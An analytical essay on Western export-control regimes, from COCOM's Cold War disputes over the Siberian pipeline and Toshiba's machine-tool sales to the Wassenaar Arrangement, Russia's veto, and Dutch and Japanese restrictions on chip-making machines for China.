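The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas 4,650 kilometres to the Soviet Union's western border, for sale in West Germany, France, Italy and elsewhere. West European firms won contracts worth about $4 billion to equip it. *The Iran nuclear deal crisis* (2018), a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, traces the dispute to different assessments of the Soviet threat. The Reagan administration expected the pipeline to prolong the Soviet regime by earning it foreign currency, and to give Moscow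 influence over the countries that bought the gas. West European governments thought economic ties made the Soviet Union less dangerous and might eventually lead it to reform.

They also had more practical motives. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) reported that they mainly wanted to depend less on oil from OPEC, the exporters' cartel. Soviet gas was relatively cheap and would supply only about 3% of their energy. The contracts also brought perhaps several tens of thousands of jobs, many in depressed regions.

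In December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law. The United States responded with sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, and suspended export licences for American oil and gas equipment. At a summit in Versailles in June 1982, Reagan asked the allies to restrict credit and tighten export controls through COCOM, but they conceded little. On 18 June he extended the American ban to US-controlled firms in Europe and to European firms that used American designs under licence, even if they had already signed contracts.

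This was an attempt to use a chokepoint. The pipeline's compressors needed 120 large turbines. Three European firms were building them to a design by the American company General Electric, which was to supply the rotors. The French firm Alsthom was the only European licensee that had the facilities to make the rotors itself, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

The European governments told their firms to go ahead. France ordered its companies to honour their Soviet contracts, and Italy promised that the contracts would stand. West Germany claimed that it could not legally stop its turbine-maker, whose parent company risked bankruptcy without the $265 million order. On 2 August the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, forbade four companies to comply with the American embargo. One of them was in Clydebank, where unemployment was close to 20%. Cockfield complained that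 the United States was still shipping large quantities of grain to the Soviet Union while it expected its allies to bear the brunt of sanctions (Hansard, 1982).

Ten days later the European Community (1982) sent Washington a legal protest. It argued that a state may make rules for its own territory and its own nationals, and that goods and technology have no nationality. It also pointed out that the Americans had based the ban on their foreign-policy powers, not their separate national-security powers. COCOM was an agreement about security, so its members had not promised to support American policy on Poland.

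European firms began to ship equipment in late August. By October the United States had blacklisted twelve of them, but in November Reagan lifted the sanctions. The CIA had expected the sanctions to delay full deliveries by about a year; according to Bruegel, builders finished the pipeline in 1984, as planned.

The United States controlled a critical part but still lost the dispute, because a French firm could make the same part and the French government was willing to order it to do so. The dispute harmed relations within the alliance more than it harmed COCOM, because Reagan had acted outside the committee and the Europeans could defy him without breaking its rules.

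### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The next scandal involved firms that deceived their own governments. In April 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB arranged to buy four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by Toshiba. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that the machines were two storeys high, cost $17.4 million in all and could shape a propeller thirty feet across. A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter and so harder to find. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided the machines.

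COCOM banned the sale of such machines if they had three or more independent axes of movement, and these had nine. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model with two axes, Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for that simpler model, and both companies received licences. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more machines, each with five axes, for $10.7 million and described them as drilling machines.

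The company had turned down a similar Soviet offer in the mid-1970s, then saw a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently take the order, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. Toshiba employees who visited the Leningrad shipyard later said they had seen a French machine milling a propeller there, The Christian Science Monitor reported. They had an interest in blaming someone else, but Lind and Mastanduno report that the French government defended a sale of this kind, arguing that the machines were only slightly above COCOM's limit and that COCOM did not work very well. Norwegian police also found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

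Japan was slow to accept American intelligence on the machines. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in a CIA journal, gives the chronology. The United States confronted Japan in 1986, and Japan denied the charge. In December, relying on information from Toshiba, Japan rejected a fuller account. The United States presented its evidence to COCOM in January 1987, and Norway soon began a serious investigation. Japan admitted the violation only between May and July, after the story had reached the American press and Congress.

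The intelligence officer who wrote the article had worked on the case and recalls that some Pentagon officials leaked the evidence to argue for more spending on submarines, while some in Congress used it to stoke anger at Japan over the trade deficit. This is unlikely to have made the evidence more convincing in Tokyo.

Nobody established how much damage the sales did. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

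Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more. A court convicted the company and two executives, and senior figures at both Toshiba companies resigned. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. In August 1988 Congress added trade sanctions against the firms, although the administration had argued that helping Japan and Norway improve their controls would do more good.

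Toshiba Machine's two sales brought in about $28 million. Even if all of that had been profit, a $100 million fine would have deterred the company if it had thought the chance of detection was above 28%. But it had seen a competitor apparently make such a sale without punishment, so it probably expected neither detection nor a penalty on that scale.

### How much it slowed the Soviet Union

Most estimates of COCOM's effect come from officials with a stake in export controls, including two that Lind and Mastanduno cite. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years to 4 to 6 within a decade. The calculation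 relied on documents from a defector who had worked in the KGB's technology directorate.

The figures are hard to reconcile. If the lead was at least ten years in the mid-1970s and still at least four in the mid-1980s, it should have been well above five in 1978. The two estimates may have measured different parts of the industry. We can't infer from either how large the lead would have been without controls.

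Soviet spies got round many of the restrictions. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. This is evidence that the controls leaked, but it also suggests that the Soviet Union could not simply buy what it wanted.

The Soviet Union did not make good use of all the Western technology it got. Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas, and adopting new methods could make them miss those quotas. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, found plant managers who made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. He concluded that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on the Soviet military. Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to the Soviet economy's own failings.

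The officials and businesspeople whom OTA interviewed in 1979 expected only a small change if COCOM disappeared. They thought their governments would keep restricting weapons but relax some controls on dual-use goods. In Downs and colleagues' terms, COCOM was therefore shallow on weapons and somewhat deeper on industrial technology, which is where members quarrelled and cheated.

Lind and Mastanduno, who advise against a new COCOM aimed at China, think the old one clearly failed if its purpose was to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but they find the record less clear if its purpose was to preserve a Western lead. They also stress that COCOM suffered from violations and mistrust even though its members were formal allies against the Soviet Union and did at most a tenth of their trade with the Soviet bloc.

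COCOM's endurance is the best argument on the other side. It lasted more than three times as long as the average defensive alliance in Duffield's figures, and it survived Britain's revolt over China, détente and the pipeline dispute. Members completed seven reviews of the lists between 1954 and 1975 and began another in 1979, so they did keep the rules up to date. OTA thought that the members' regular contact was valuable in itself and would be the most important loss if COCOM ended.

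COCOM survived decades of disagreement about its target, the Soviet Union. It closed on 31 March 1994, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, little more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Members kept its control list until they set up a looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

A COCOM member that disliked a rule could seek an exception, bargain for a shorter list or quietly ignore the rule. This probably both weakened COCOM and helped it last, because members seldom had a reason to leave. The United States tolerated these practices for most of the period. The two times it tried hardest to impose its own view, over steel pipe in 1962 and the gas pipeline in 1982, most of its allies refused.

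### Fear and trade as causes

A government may want fewer controls because it perceives little threat or because it has a commercial interest in the trade, and much of COCOM's history fits either explanation. A few episodes help to distinguish the two.

The Korean War is the best evidence that threat perception shaped COCOM's controls. The embargo list more than tripled between 1949 and 1952. American aid to Western Europe fell by more than 60% over the same years, so greater American leverage is unlikely to explain the growth. Europe still had a commercial interest in Eastern trade, and the main change was that governments had become more afraid.

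In the pipeline dispute, commercial interest influenced a government that shared much of the American view. The Spectator (1982) observed that it was one thing for the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, to call for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics and "quite another to risk 3,200 British jobs and £134 million in contracts". Britain and its neighbours also objected to another country giving orders to their firms, and would probably have done so even if they had agreed with Reagan about the Soviet Union.

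The Toshiba case shows that agreement among governments about a danger does not guarantee that their companies will act on it. Japan's leaders were increasingly worried about Soviet forces in the Far East, and the prime minister accused Toshiba Machine of betraying the country. The company made the sale because it stood to gain, and the trade ministry failed to check what it was licensing.

The United States was the most worried member throughout, but it also accommodated commercial interests by selling grain and requesting hundreds of exceptions a year. The French, by contrast, criticised Carter's refusal to allow the computer sale to the Soviet Union, even though a French firm won the contract as a result. Commercial interest alone would have led them to welcome the refusal.

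COCOM never published its debates on the lists, so historians reconstruct them from the papers of individual governments. In Gong's documents, delegates argue about warheads in one meeting and their governments plan trade fairs in the next. Historians can establish from such papers which arguments officials used, but not how much each one mattered. The belief that trade would make the Soviet Union less aggressive suited European exporters very well, but many officials may have held it sincerely.

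The documentary record is less complete for the 1980s. The CIA released its account of the Toshiba case only in 2014, without the author's name and with several passages missing.

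## The Wassenaar Arrangement: common lists with national decisions

The Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, keeps a common list of sensitive goods but lets each member decide whether to sell them. Governments that disagree about China can therefore take part without much friction, and all 33 founding members still belong. But one member can sell what another has refused to sell. As under COCOM, changing the list requires consensus, and since 2022 Russia has used this rule to hold up new entries.

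### From COCOM to Wassenaar

COCOM's seventeen members agreed in November 1993 to close it, before they had a replacement. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), a compilation of its rules and public statements, gives the chronology. The new common lists took effect only in November 1996, 31 months after COCOM ended. In the meantime, governments applied the old lists under their own laws. This fits what officials told OTA in 1979, that little would change without COCOM, though by 1994 the Soviet Union no longer existed as a potential buyer.

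Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995, so former targets of the embargo helped found its successor. The first plenary, a meeting of all the members, broke off in April 1996 without consensus, but the members agreed on the founding rules in July. The arrangement now has 42 members, including every EU country except Cyprus.

### What members promise

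Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), members control everything on two lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods and technology. The dual-use list has a subset of sensitive items that are treated more strictly, and some of those count as very sensitive.

Members have to report more about sensitive dual-use items than about ordinary ones. Governments report their refusals for ordinary items twice a year, as totals. They report each refusal for a sensitive item separately within 60 days, and twice a year they report how many units they have licensed to each country. Members also tell each other every six months about deliveries of tanks, warships, missiles and other major arms.

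Members do not promise to refuse any sale. The decision to sell is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and one member's refusal does not bind the others. Members call this national discretion. The only check on undercutting is that a government that licenses a sensitive item must tell the others if one of them refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years. It has up to 60 days after the approval to do so, and the goods may have left the country by then.

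| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 7 at first, 17 at the end | 33 at first, 42 now, including Russia |
| Target | Communist countries | None named |
| Changing the list | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Selling a listed item | One member's objection blocked the sale | Each government decides alone |
| Selling what a partner refused | Not allowed, unless a government declared a national interest | Allowed, with a report afterwards if the item is sensitive |

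Even the duty to control listed items is not quite uniform. In a footnote to the rules, Russia and Ukraine call the dual-use list a "reference list" that helps them select goods. The footnote also named France until 2009, when France asked the others to remove it. French officials had told OTA thirty years earlier that they would prefer general guidelines to COCOM's case-by-case decisions, and France seems to have treated the Wassenaar list as a set of such guidelines for a while.

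### Selling to China

China is not a member, and the arrangement does not target it. Suppose an American firm applies to sell a listed machine tool to a Chinese aircraft factory. The US government refuses because it expects the factory to make fighter parts, and it reports the refusal. The factory then orders a similar machine from a German firm. The German government reads the American report, decides the factory is civilian and grants a licence. Germany informs the other members within 60 days if the machine is a sensitive item, but need not report the licence if it is an ordinary one.

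Both governments have followed the rules, and neither has had to persuade the other about China. Under COCOM, they would have argued over the order in Paris, and the American objection would normally have stopped it. National discretion avoids that argument, but the American firm loses a sale and the Chinese factory still gets its machine. When several members make the same item, the least worried supplier in effect sets the level of control, as in Hirshleifer's weakest-link case.

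American machine-tool makers have called this national discretion a failure. In the early 2000s their trade association complained to Congress that Washington delayed or refused licences for machines that European governments readily let their own firms sell to China. The rules do have this effect, but the association had a commercial interest in complaining, since looser American licensing would have helped its members at least as much as stricter European licensing.

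The arrangement looks better when judged by its own aims. Its founders wanted to promote "transparency and greater responsibility" in sales of arms and dual-use goods, and they expressly ruled out directing it against any state. Members have kept revising the lists, and the EU copies them into law. When a government refuses to sell a sensitive item, it reports the buyer, the stated use and its reason. A licensing officer in a small country can then benefit from what a larger country's intelligence service has learned, whatever either government thinks of China.

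Outsiders can't tell how often these warnings change a decision, because members keep the reports confidential. The rules, lists and membership are public, so it is easy to see what governments have promised and when they changed it, but governments don't publish through Wassenaar which licences they grant. Two members could apply the same list and have very different policies on China.

Members themselves receive incomplete information. The half-yearly reports on sensitive items give the type of item, the quantity and the destination country, but they need not name the buyer. A government could learn that a partner had licensed four machines for China without learning whether they went to a carmaker or a missile plant, unless it asked through diplomatic channels. The reporting duties also cover only sales to non-members, so members need not report what they sell to Russia, which is a member.

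### The control on intrusion software

A shared list depends on good definitions, and members got one badly wrong in December 2013. Journalists and campaigners had found that repressive governments had European surveillance products. One was FinFisher, spyware from the Anglo-German firm Gamma that could take over a target's computer. Members responded by adding controls related to "intrusion software."

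The participating states defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the device would run instructions from outside.

Members listed the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" includes know-how, so an email that explains a method can count as an export.

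Security researchers objected that this wording covered much of their defensive work. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, often by changing the program's execution path. Defenders write exploits too, because the clearest way to prove that a flaw is serious is to show that an outsider can use it to run code. A researcher in Boston who explained her exploit to a manufacturer in Seoul might be exporting technology for developing intrusion software, and might have to wait for a licence while the flaw remained unfixed. The wording also covered some tools that companies use to test their own networks by attacking them.

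The drafters had foreseen part of the problem and excluded some products, such as debuggers. But their definition described a technique that both attackers and defenders use, although their real concern was who would buy the software and for what purpose.

The dispute grew in May 2015, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed rules to put the controls into American law. Most public comments were hostile. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its staff discuss flaws with people in many countries. That autumn, legal uncertainty over Japan's version of the controls led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a Tokyo contest that rewarded researchers for finding flaws in phones.

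The Bureau did not go ahead with its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to reopen the text. The members failed to agree on a full solution in 2016. In December 2017 they exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", meaning with those responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. They also narrowed the entry on systems and software, so that it referred to command and control of intrusion software instead of operating and communicating with it.

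The amended controls took effect in the United States in March 2022, more than eight years after members had adopted the original version. The EU applied the original version from the end of 2014 and did not adopt the amendments until December 2018. National discretion limited the damage by letting the United States put off a rule it had helped to adopt, but researchers in the EU had to work under the original version for almost four years. The exemption may still be too narrow for them. It clearly covers a researcher who warns the manufacturer, but its coverage is less clear for two researchers in different countries who are privately working out whether a flaw exists.

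People who test AI models also devise ways to bypass safeguards so that developers can fix the flaws. A rule against sharing these methods would do similar harm if it exempted defensive work only after testers complained.

### Russia and the consensus rule

Correcting the definition took four years, and consensus has been harder to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both countries are still members. The founding rules include no procedure for expelling a member and require consensus for every decision, so Russia could presumably block its own removal.

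The arrangement's public statements show little sign of difficulty. In the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the Irish chair reported that work on the lists had "progressed". The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions Russia only in its list of members. In its yearbook entry on 2023, SIPRI remarked on how little the members of export control regimes acknowledged such problems in public.

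The EU has been franker about why Wassenaar and the other control regimes made few changes to their lists in 2024. In a memorandum attached to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission blames difficulties in reaching agreement, which it attributes to Russia's behaviour since the invasion. It does not say which proposals Russia opposed or what reasons Russia gave.

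Although Russia has blocked some changes, members agreed in December 2025 to update the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others, and to remove some underwater lights and temperature sensors that no longer mattered militarily. Delays also have other causes. The plenary meets once a year, and the pandemic prevented it from meeting in 2020 and 2021. Adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to a commentary published by CFISS, a Bangladeshi think tank. The EU then needs most of another year to copy each change into its law.

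### Matching controls outside the consensus

Some members have bypassed Russia by writing the same new controls into their national laws. Spain did so in 2023, and France, Britain, Canada and the United States followed in 2024. The controls covered quantum computers and equipment for making advanced semiconductors, among other things.

Several of these governments set the same unusual threshold for quantum computers, restricting those with 34 or more qubits (their basic units) if the error rates were low enough. They did not publish their reasons for choosing 34, or any agreement with each other. They are very unlikely to have all chosen the number separately, so they must have coordinated in private or drawn on a common draft.

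The American rule, issued in September 2024, also rewards countries that adopt equivalent controls by letting American firms send them many of the newly listed items without a licence. CFISS's commentary calls this a first step toward recognising ad hoc agreements with like-minded countries. The exemption works much like mutual recognition, since Washington relies on the other government to control what happens to the goods next. It also gives allies a commercial reason to match the American controls, whether or not they share American fears.

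American and EU officials also discussed a more formal solution in January 2024, which was to exclude Russia from Wassenaar or carry on without it, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2024). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the idea "Wassenaar minus one". But the remaining 41 members include India, Turkey, Hungary and South Africa, whose relations with Russia and China differ widely from those of the United States. If the new body kept the consensus rule, any of them could block its decisions.

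Matching national controls need support only from the countries that make the goods. That support is much easier to get for quantum computers, which few countries can build, than it would be for machine tools. But outsiders cannot easily tell who has agreed to what, and a government that has made no public promise can withdraw quietly.

The national lists also caused a problem inside the EU, where goods move freely between countries. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, names seven EU members with their own lists: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. An exporter might need a licence in one of these countries but not in a neighbouring one. EU law partly remedies this by allowing a member state to require licences for items on another's national list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control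 lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published its latest compilation of those lists in July 2026.

A common European list is a fuller remedy, but the European Commission may add items only in line with commitments that member states have accepted under treaties or in the international regimes. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as a sufficient legal basis for adding the items to the European list, although Wassenaar's members had been unable to agree on adding them to its own list.

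Controls on the first of these items became law across the EU on 15 November 2025, in what exporters call the 500 series. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, another law firm's summary, reports that the items include quantum technologies, advanced computing and chip-making equipment, and that Britain planned to adopt controls too. All 27 EU governments accepted the new commitments, including several that had little to lose because none of their firms make these items.

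This is good evidence that allies can update common rules when a hostile member blocks the official route, but weaker evidence that they agree about China. The new controls don't single out a country, so one government may support them because of Russia's war, another because it fears Chinese weapons, and a third to keep easy access to American technology. Differences between these governments would show in how they treat applications involving Chinese buyers, but those decisions are mostly confidential.

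The EU has since extended the series with an update in September 2026, which took effect on 20 November. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update combined what the regimes had agreed in 2025 with further commitments that EU governments had accepted as Wassenaar members. According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a software company's guide for exporters, the additions include more types of advanced chip and some equipment for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. In July, the European Commission had also asked to keep its power to amend the list for another five years, in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

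The Wassenaar Arrangement's own lists had not changed since December 2025, according to its *Control Lists* page in late November 2026. Its members, including Russia, were due to meet in Vienna in December 2026 to revise the lists again and mark the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

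## The Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making machines

The Wassenaar list covers only the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and Russia can veto additions to it. The United States therefore dealt directly with the two allies that make these machines, the Netherlands and Japan. Since 2023 both have restricted sales of advanced models to China, although neither sees China quite as the United States does. They acted largely under American pressure, and by late 2026 the Dutch government was openly opposing an American bill that would force it to go further.

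### Why Washington needed both countries

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print a circuit on a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while DUV machines, the older type, use 193 or more. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

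Dutch and Japanese firms together had more than 99% of the world market for the main types of lithography machine in 2019, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines, but both ASML and Nikon of Japan make immersion DUV machines. If the Netherlands alone had restricted immersion machines, Chinese factories could have ordered them from Nikon. This was close to Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, since neither country's control would have been very effective without the other's.

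The United States also needed both countries' cooperation to keep its own controls effective. American firms were the only suppliers of 11 types of advanced chip-making equipment. Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of these markets because they would have had to spend billions on research to win a small share from the American leaders. But if the American firms left China, a newcomer could have the Chinese market to itself and might later compete with them elsewhere. CSIS estimates that China would need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

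### From EUV to the rules of 2023

The Dutch government approved an EUV sale to China in 2018 but changed its mind after American lobbying and stopped licensing such sales in 2019. This was legally simple because the Wassenaar list covers EUV machines, and each member can refuse any sale at its own discretion.

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of equipment for making advanced chips in China. For processors, "advanced" meant the 16-nanometre generation or better. Chinese-owned factories could no longer buy 11 advanced types of American equipment, and factories that made advanced chips could not buy ordinary American equipment either. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, therefore lost American supplies for its 14-nanometre plants but could still buy ordinary equipment for its 28-nanometre ones.

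Washington consulted its allies but imposed its own controls before they did. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese firms were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because it wanted to prove that it would bear the costs it was asking its allies to bear. The second reason fits Martin's finding that other governments join sanctions when the leading state accepts heavy costs.

In late January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached what some officials called an "understanding" rather than a formal deal. They published no text, probably because they feared Chinese retaliation. Sources told CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines and to stop their firms from supplying substitutes for the equipment that American firms could no longer sell to China.

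Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list from 23 July 2023. The list does not mention China. Japanese firms can use a simpler procedure for exports to 42 countries and regions, but need an individual licence for exports to the rest, including China. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September and name no country. They require a licence to export immersion machines from ASML's NXT:2000i model upwards, and some other equipment.

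Washington treated South Korea and Taiwan, the other important chip-making economies in the region, differently. It gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers to keep supplying their factories in China. Lind and Mastanduno argue that this put the coalition's unity ahead of the controls' effectiveness.

### The foreign direct product rule

American export law applies to foreign goods in two main ways. First, a machine built abroad normally falls under American rules for China if controlled American parts or technology make up more than 25% of its value. Second, the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, can cover goods made with American technology, software or equipment, even if the finished product contains nothing American.

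Together, these rules give Washington a strong hold over the industry, because almost every chip factory uses some American equipment or design software. ASML also builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. European governments could defy American pipeline sanctions in 1982 because a French firm could make the critical part. ASML could not easily do without its American suppliers and its own American plants.

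In October 2023 the United States extended its export controls to certain lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese factories if they contained any American content. ASML then needed an American licence to sell two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to those factories, although the Dutch rules did not cover them.

In September 2024 the Netherlands began to require its own licences for both models, so ASML could apply to The Hague instead of Washington. ASML called this a technical change and said it would not affect its financial forecasts. The change tightened Dutch law, but its main effect was to give the Dutch government back a licensing decision that the United States had taken over.

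Three months later, the United States extended its controls to equipment from any foreign plant if the plant, or one of its major components, contained a single American chip. Lind and Mastanduno note that it initially exempted Japanese and Dutch suppliers because their governments had pledged to impose similar controls. An ally could therefore keep American officials out of its licensing decisions by adopting rules that Washington considered close enough to its own.

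Such rules can also harm American industry, because they give foreign firms a reason to design American parts out of their products. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where the American share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, partly because of export restrictions. Lithography machines are much harder to redesign, so the threat of such rules is more powerful here than in most industries, at least for some years.

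### Servicing and the MATCH Act

Lithography machines need regular repairs, spare parts and software updates, so a ban on servicing would affect machines that China already owns, while a ban on sales affects only future purchases. A servicing ban would also break ASML's contracts, which include maintenance. The Biden administration asked ASML to stop servicing machines for Chinese customers, and the second Trump administration pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict servicing. The Netherlands meanwhile widened its sales controls to cover more measuring and inspection equipment from April 2025.

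In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would extend the controls on immersion DUV machines and give allies 150 days to align their own rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). If they did not, the US Department of Commerce would restrict their firms directly. An early version would have banned servicing of the restricted machines in China. The negotiated version instead requires companies such as ASML to get American permission, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026), a report for a technology news site.

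The Dutch government rejected the bill in November. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead the United States wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

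On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) collects these objections. Its publisher, People's Daily Online, is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in publicising quarrels between allies, but the Dutch ministers' remarks to their own parliament and press were no milder.

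On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, nonetheless approved attaching the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills had a good chance of becoming law, though neither chamber had yet voted on the final text.

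The Dutch objections are mainly about who decides on the controls and what they would cost. None of the ministers argued that China was harmless or proposed resuming EUV sales. But American policy has not been consistent enough to persuade an ally that the danger overrides commerce. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and of chip-design software to China, then allowed them again by August, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. An ally that gives up sales on security grounds can reasonably object if Washington then bargains away its own controls. British ministers made a similar complaint about American grain sales during the pipeline dispute.

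### The two allies compared

The Netherlands and Japan ended up with similar controls from quite different positions.

| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Keep Dutch goods out of military programmes, avoid strategic dependence and preserve a technological lead | Prevent military use of Japanese technology, without naming a country |
| Danger from China | Espionage and theft, but no direct military threat | A powerful neighbour with a territorial dispute |
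| Legal route | A national rule under an exception in EU law | An addition to the national control list |
| Main firms affected | ASML | Tokyo Electron and Nikon |
| Main exposure to China | ASML's sales | Exports generally, and minerals for industries such as cars |

Japan has more reason than the Netherlands to fear Chinese military power. Its national security strategy of December 2022 called China its greatest strategic challenge. Dutch intelligence agencies have mostly warned about spying, and in June 2024 they reported that a Chinese hacking campaign had gone further than they first thought. A former ASML employee who allegedly stole information about the company's technology later went to work for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

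Fear of China alone does not explain how strict each government was, since it would have made Japan the easier partner. Japan accepted a broad list of equipment, but it resisted when Washington wanted to restrict chemicals, a major Japanese export, and said in March 2024 that it was not planning to widen its controls. The Netherlands, which is much further from China, refused EUV sales years before the Japanese rules.

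Governments' stated reasons also depend on what the law allows. The Wassenaar list did not cover immersion machines, so the Dutch government needed another legal basis for restricting them. It could have asked its parliament for a new law, but the ruling coalition had a thin majority. Under Article 4 of the EU's export control regulation, a government can require a licence to export unlisted goods that may help to build weapons of mass destruction. CSIS suggests that American officials stressed the link between advanced chips and Chinese nuclear weapons partly to remind the Dutch of this power.

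The Dutch government used Article 9, which allows national controls on grounds of public security. So it had to present the decision as a matter of security, whatever mix of fear, pressure and commercial interests had led to it. Its official explanation is therefore weak evidence of how afraid it was.

### Fear, pressure or control

The Dutch and Japanese governments may have joined because they shared American fears, because Washington pressed them, or because they wanted to keep control of licensing. These explanations lead to different predictions about when the allies would act and how far they would go.

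The Dutch and Japanese governments probably did not act mainly out of fear, or they would have moved before the Americans asked. The Dutch approved an EUV sale in 2018 and withdrew it only after American lobbying. Both governments adopted their main controls after the American rules of October 2022. But shared fear made the American request acceptable. Breton, then an EU commissioner, said in early 2023 that Europe could not allow China to have the most advanced technologies, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, wrote that this would be "the century of democracy and thus the century of America".

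Pressure explains the timing much better. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress". He said there were "hammers in the background", meaning extraterritorial controls that Washington did not want to use because they would do so much diplomatic damage. In July 2024 the administration told allies it was considering its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. The Dutch decision on the two older models followed within two months.

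This account comes from one anonymous official who spoke in August 2024, well after the original deal. American officials may also overestimate how much their threats achieved. CSIS, writing soon after the deal, gave a more flattering account in which Washington succeeded because it took its allies' concerns seriously, including their wish for secrecy. CSIS also relied partly on officials, who had reason to present the deal as a diplomatic success. Both accounts could be true if American negotiators were considerate about the details but made clear what would happen if the allies refused.

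The Dutch government's wish to keep control explains the form of its rules, especially in September 2024. The United States already required licences for the two older models, so greater fear of China would not have required a new Dutch rule. Copying the American rule made sense if the Dutch wanted to decide on individual sales themselves. The same wish also explains why Jetten's government could accept restrictions on ASML but fight a bill giving the US Department of Commerce the final say.

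However, the Dutch had to defend their control only because the United States threatened it. Without American pressure, they could have kept full control by doing nothing. Most plausibly, American pressure led both governments to act, some shared concern made this tolerable, and the wish for control shaped how the Dutch did it. The evidence is weaker for Japan, because the former official spoke only about the Netherlands and Japan had stronger security reasons of its own.

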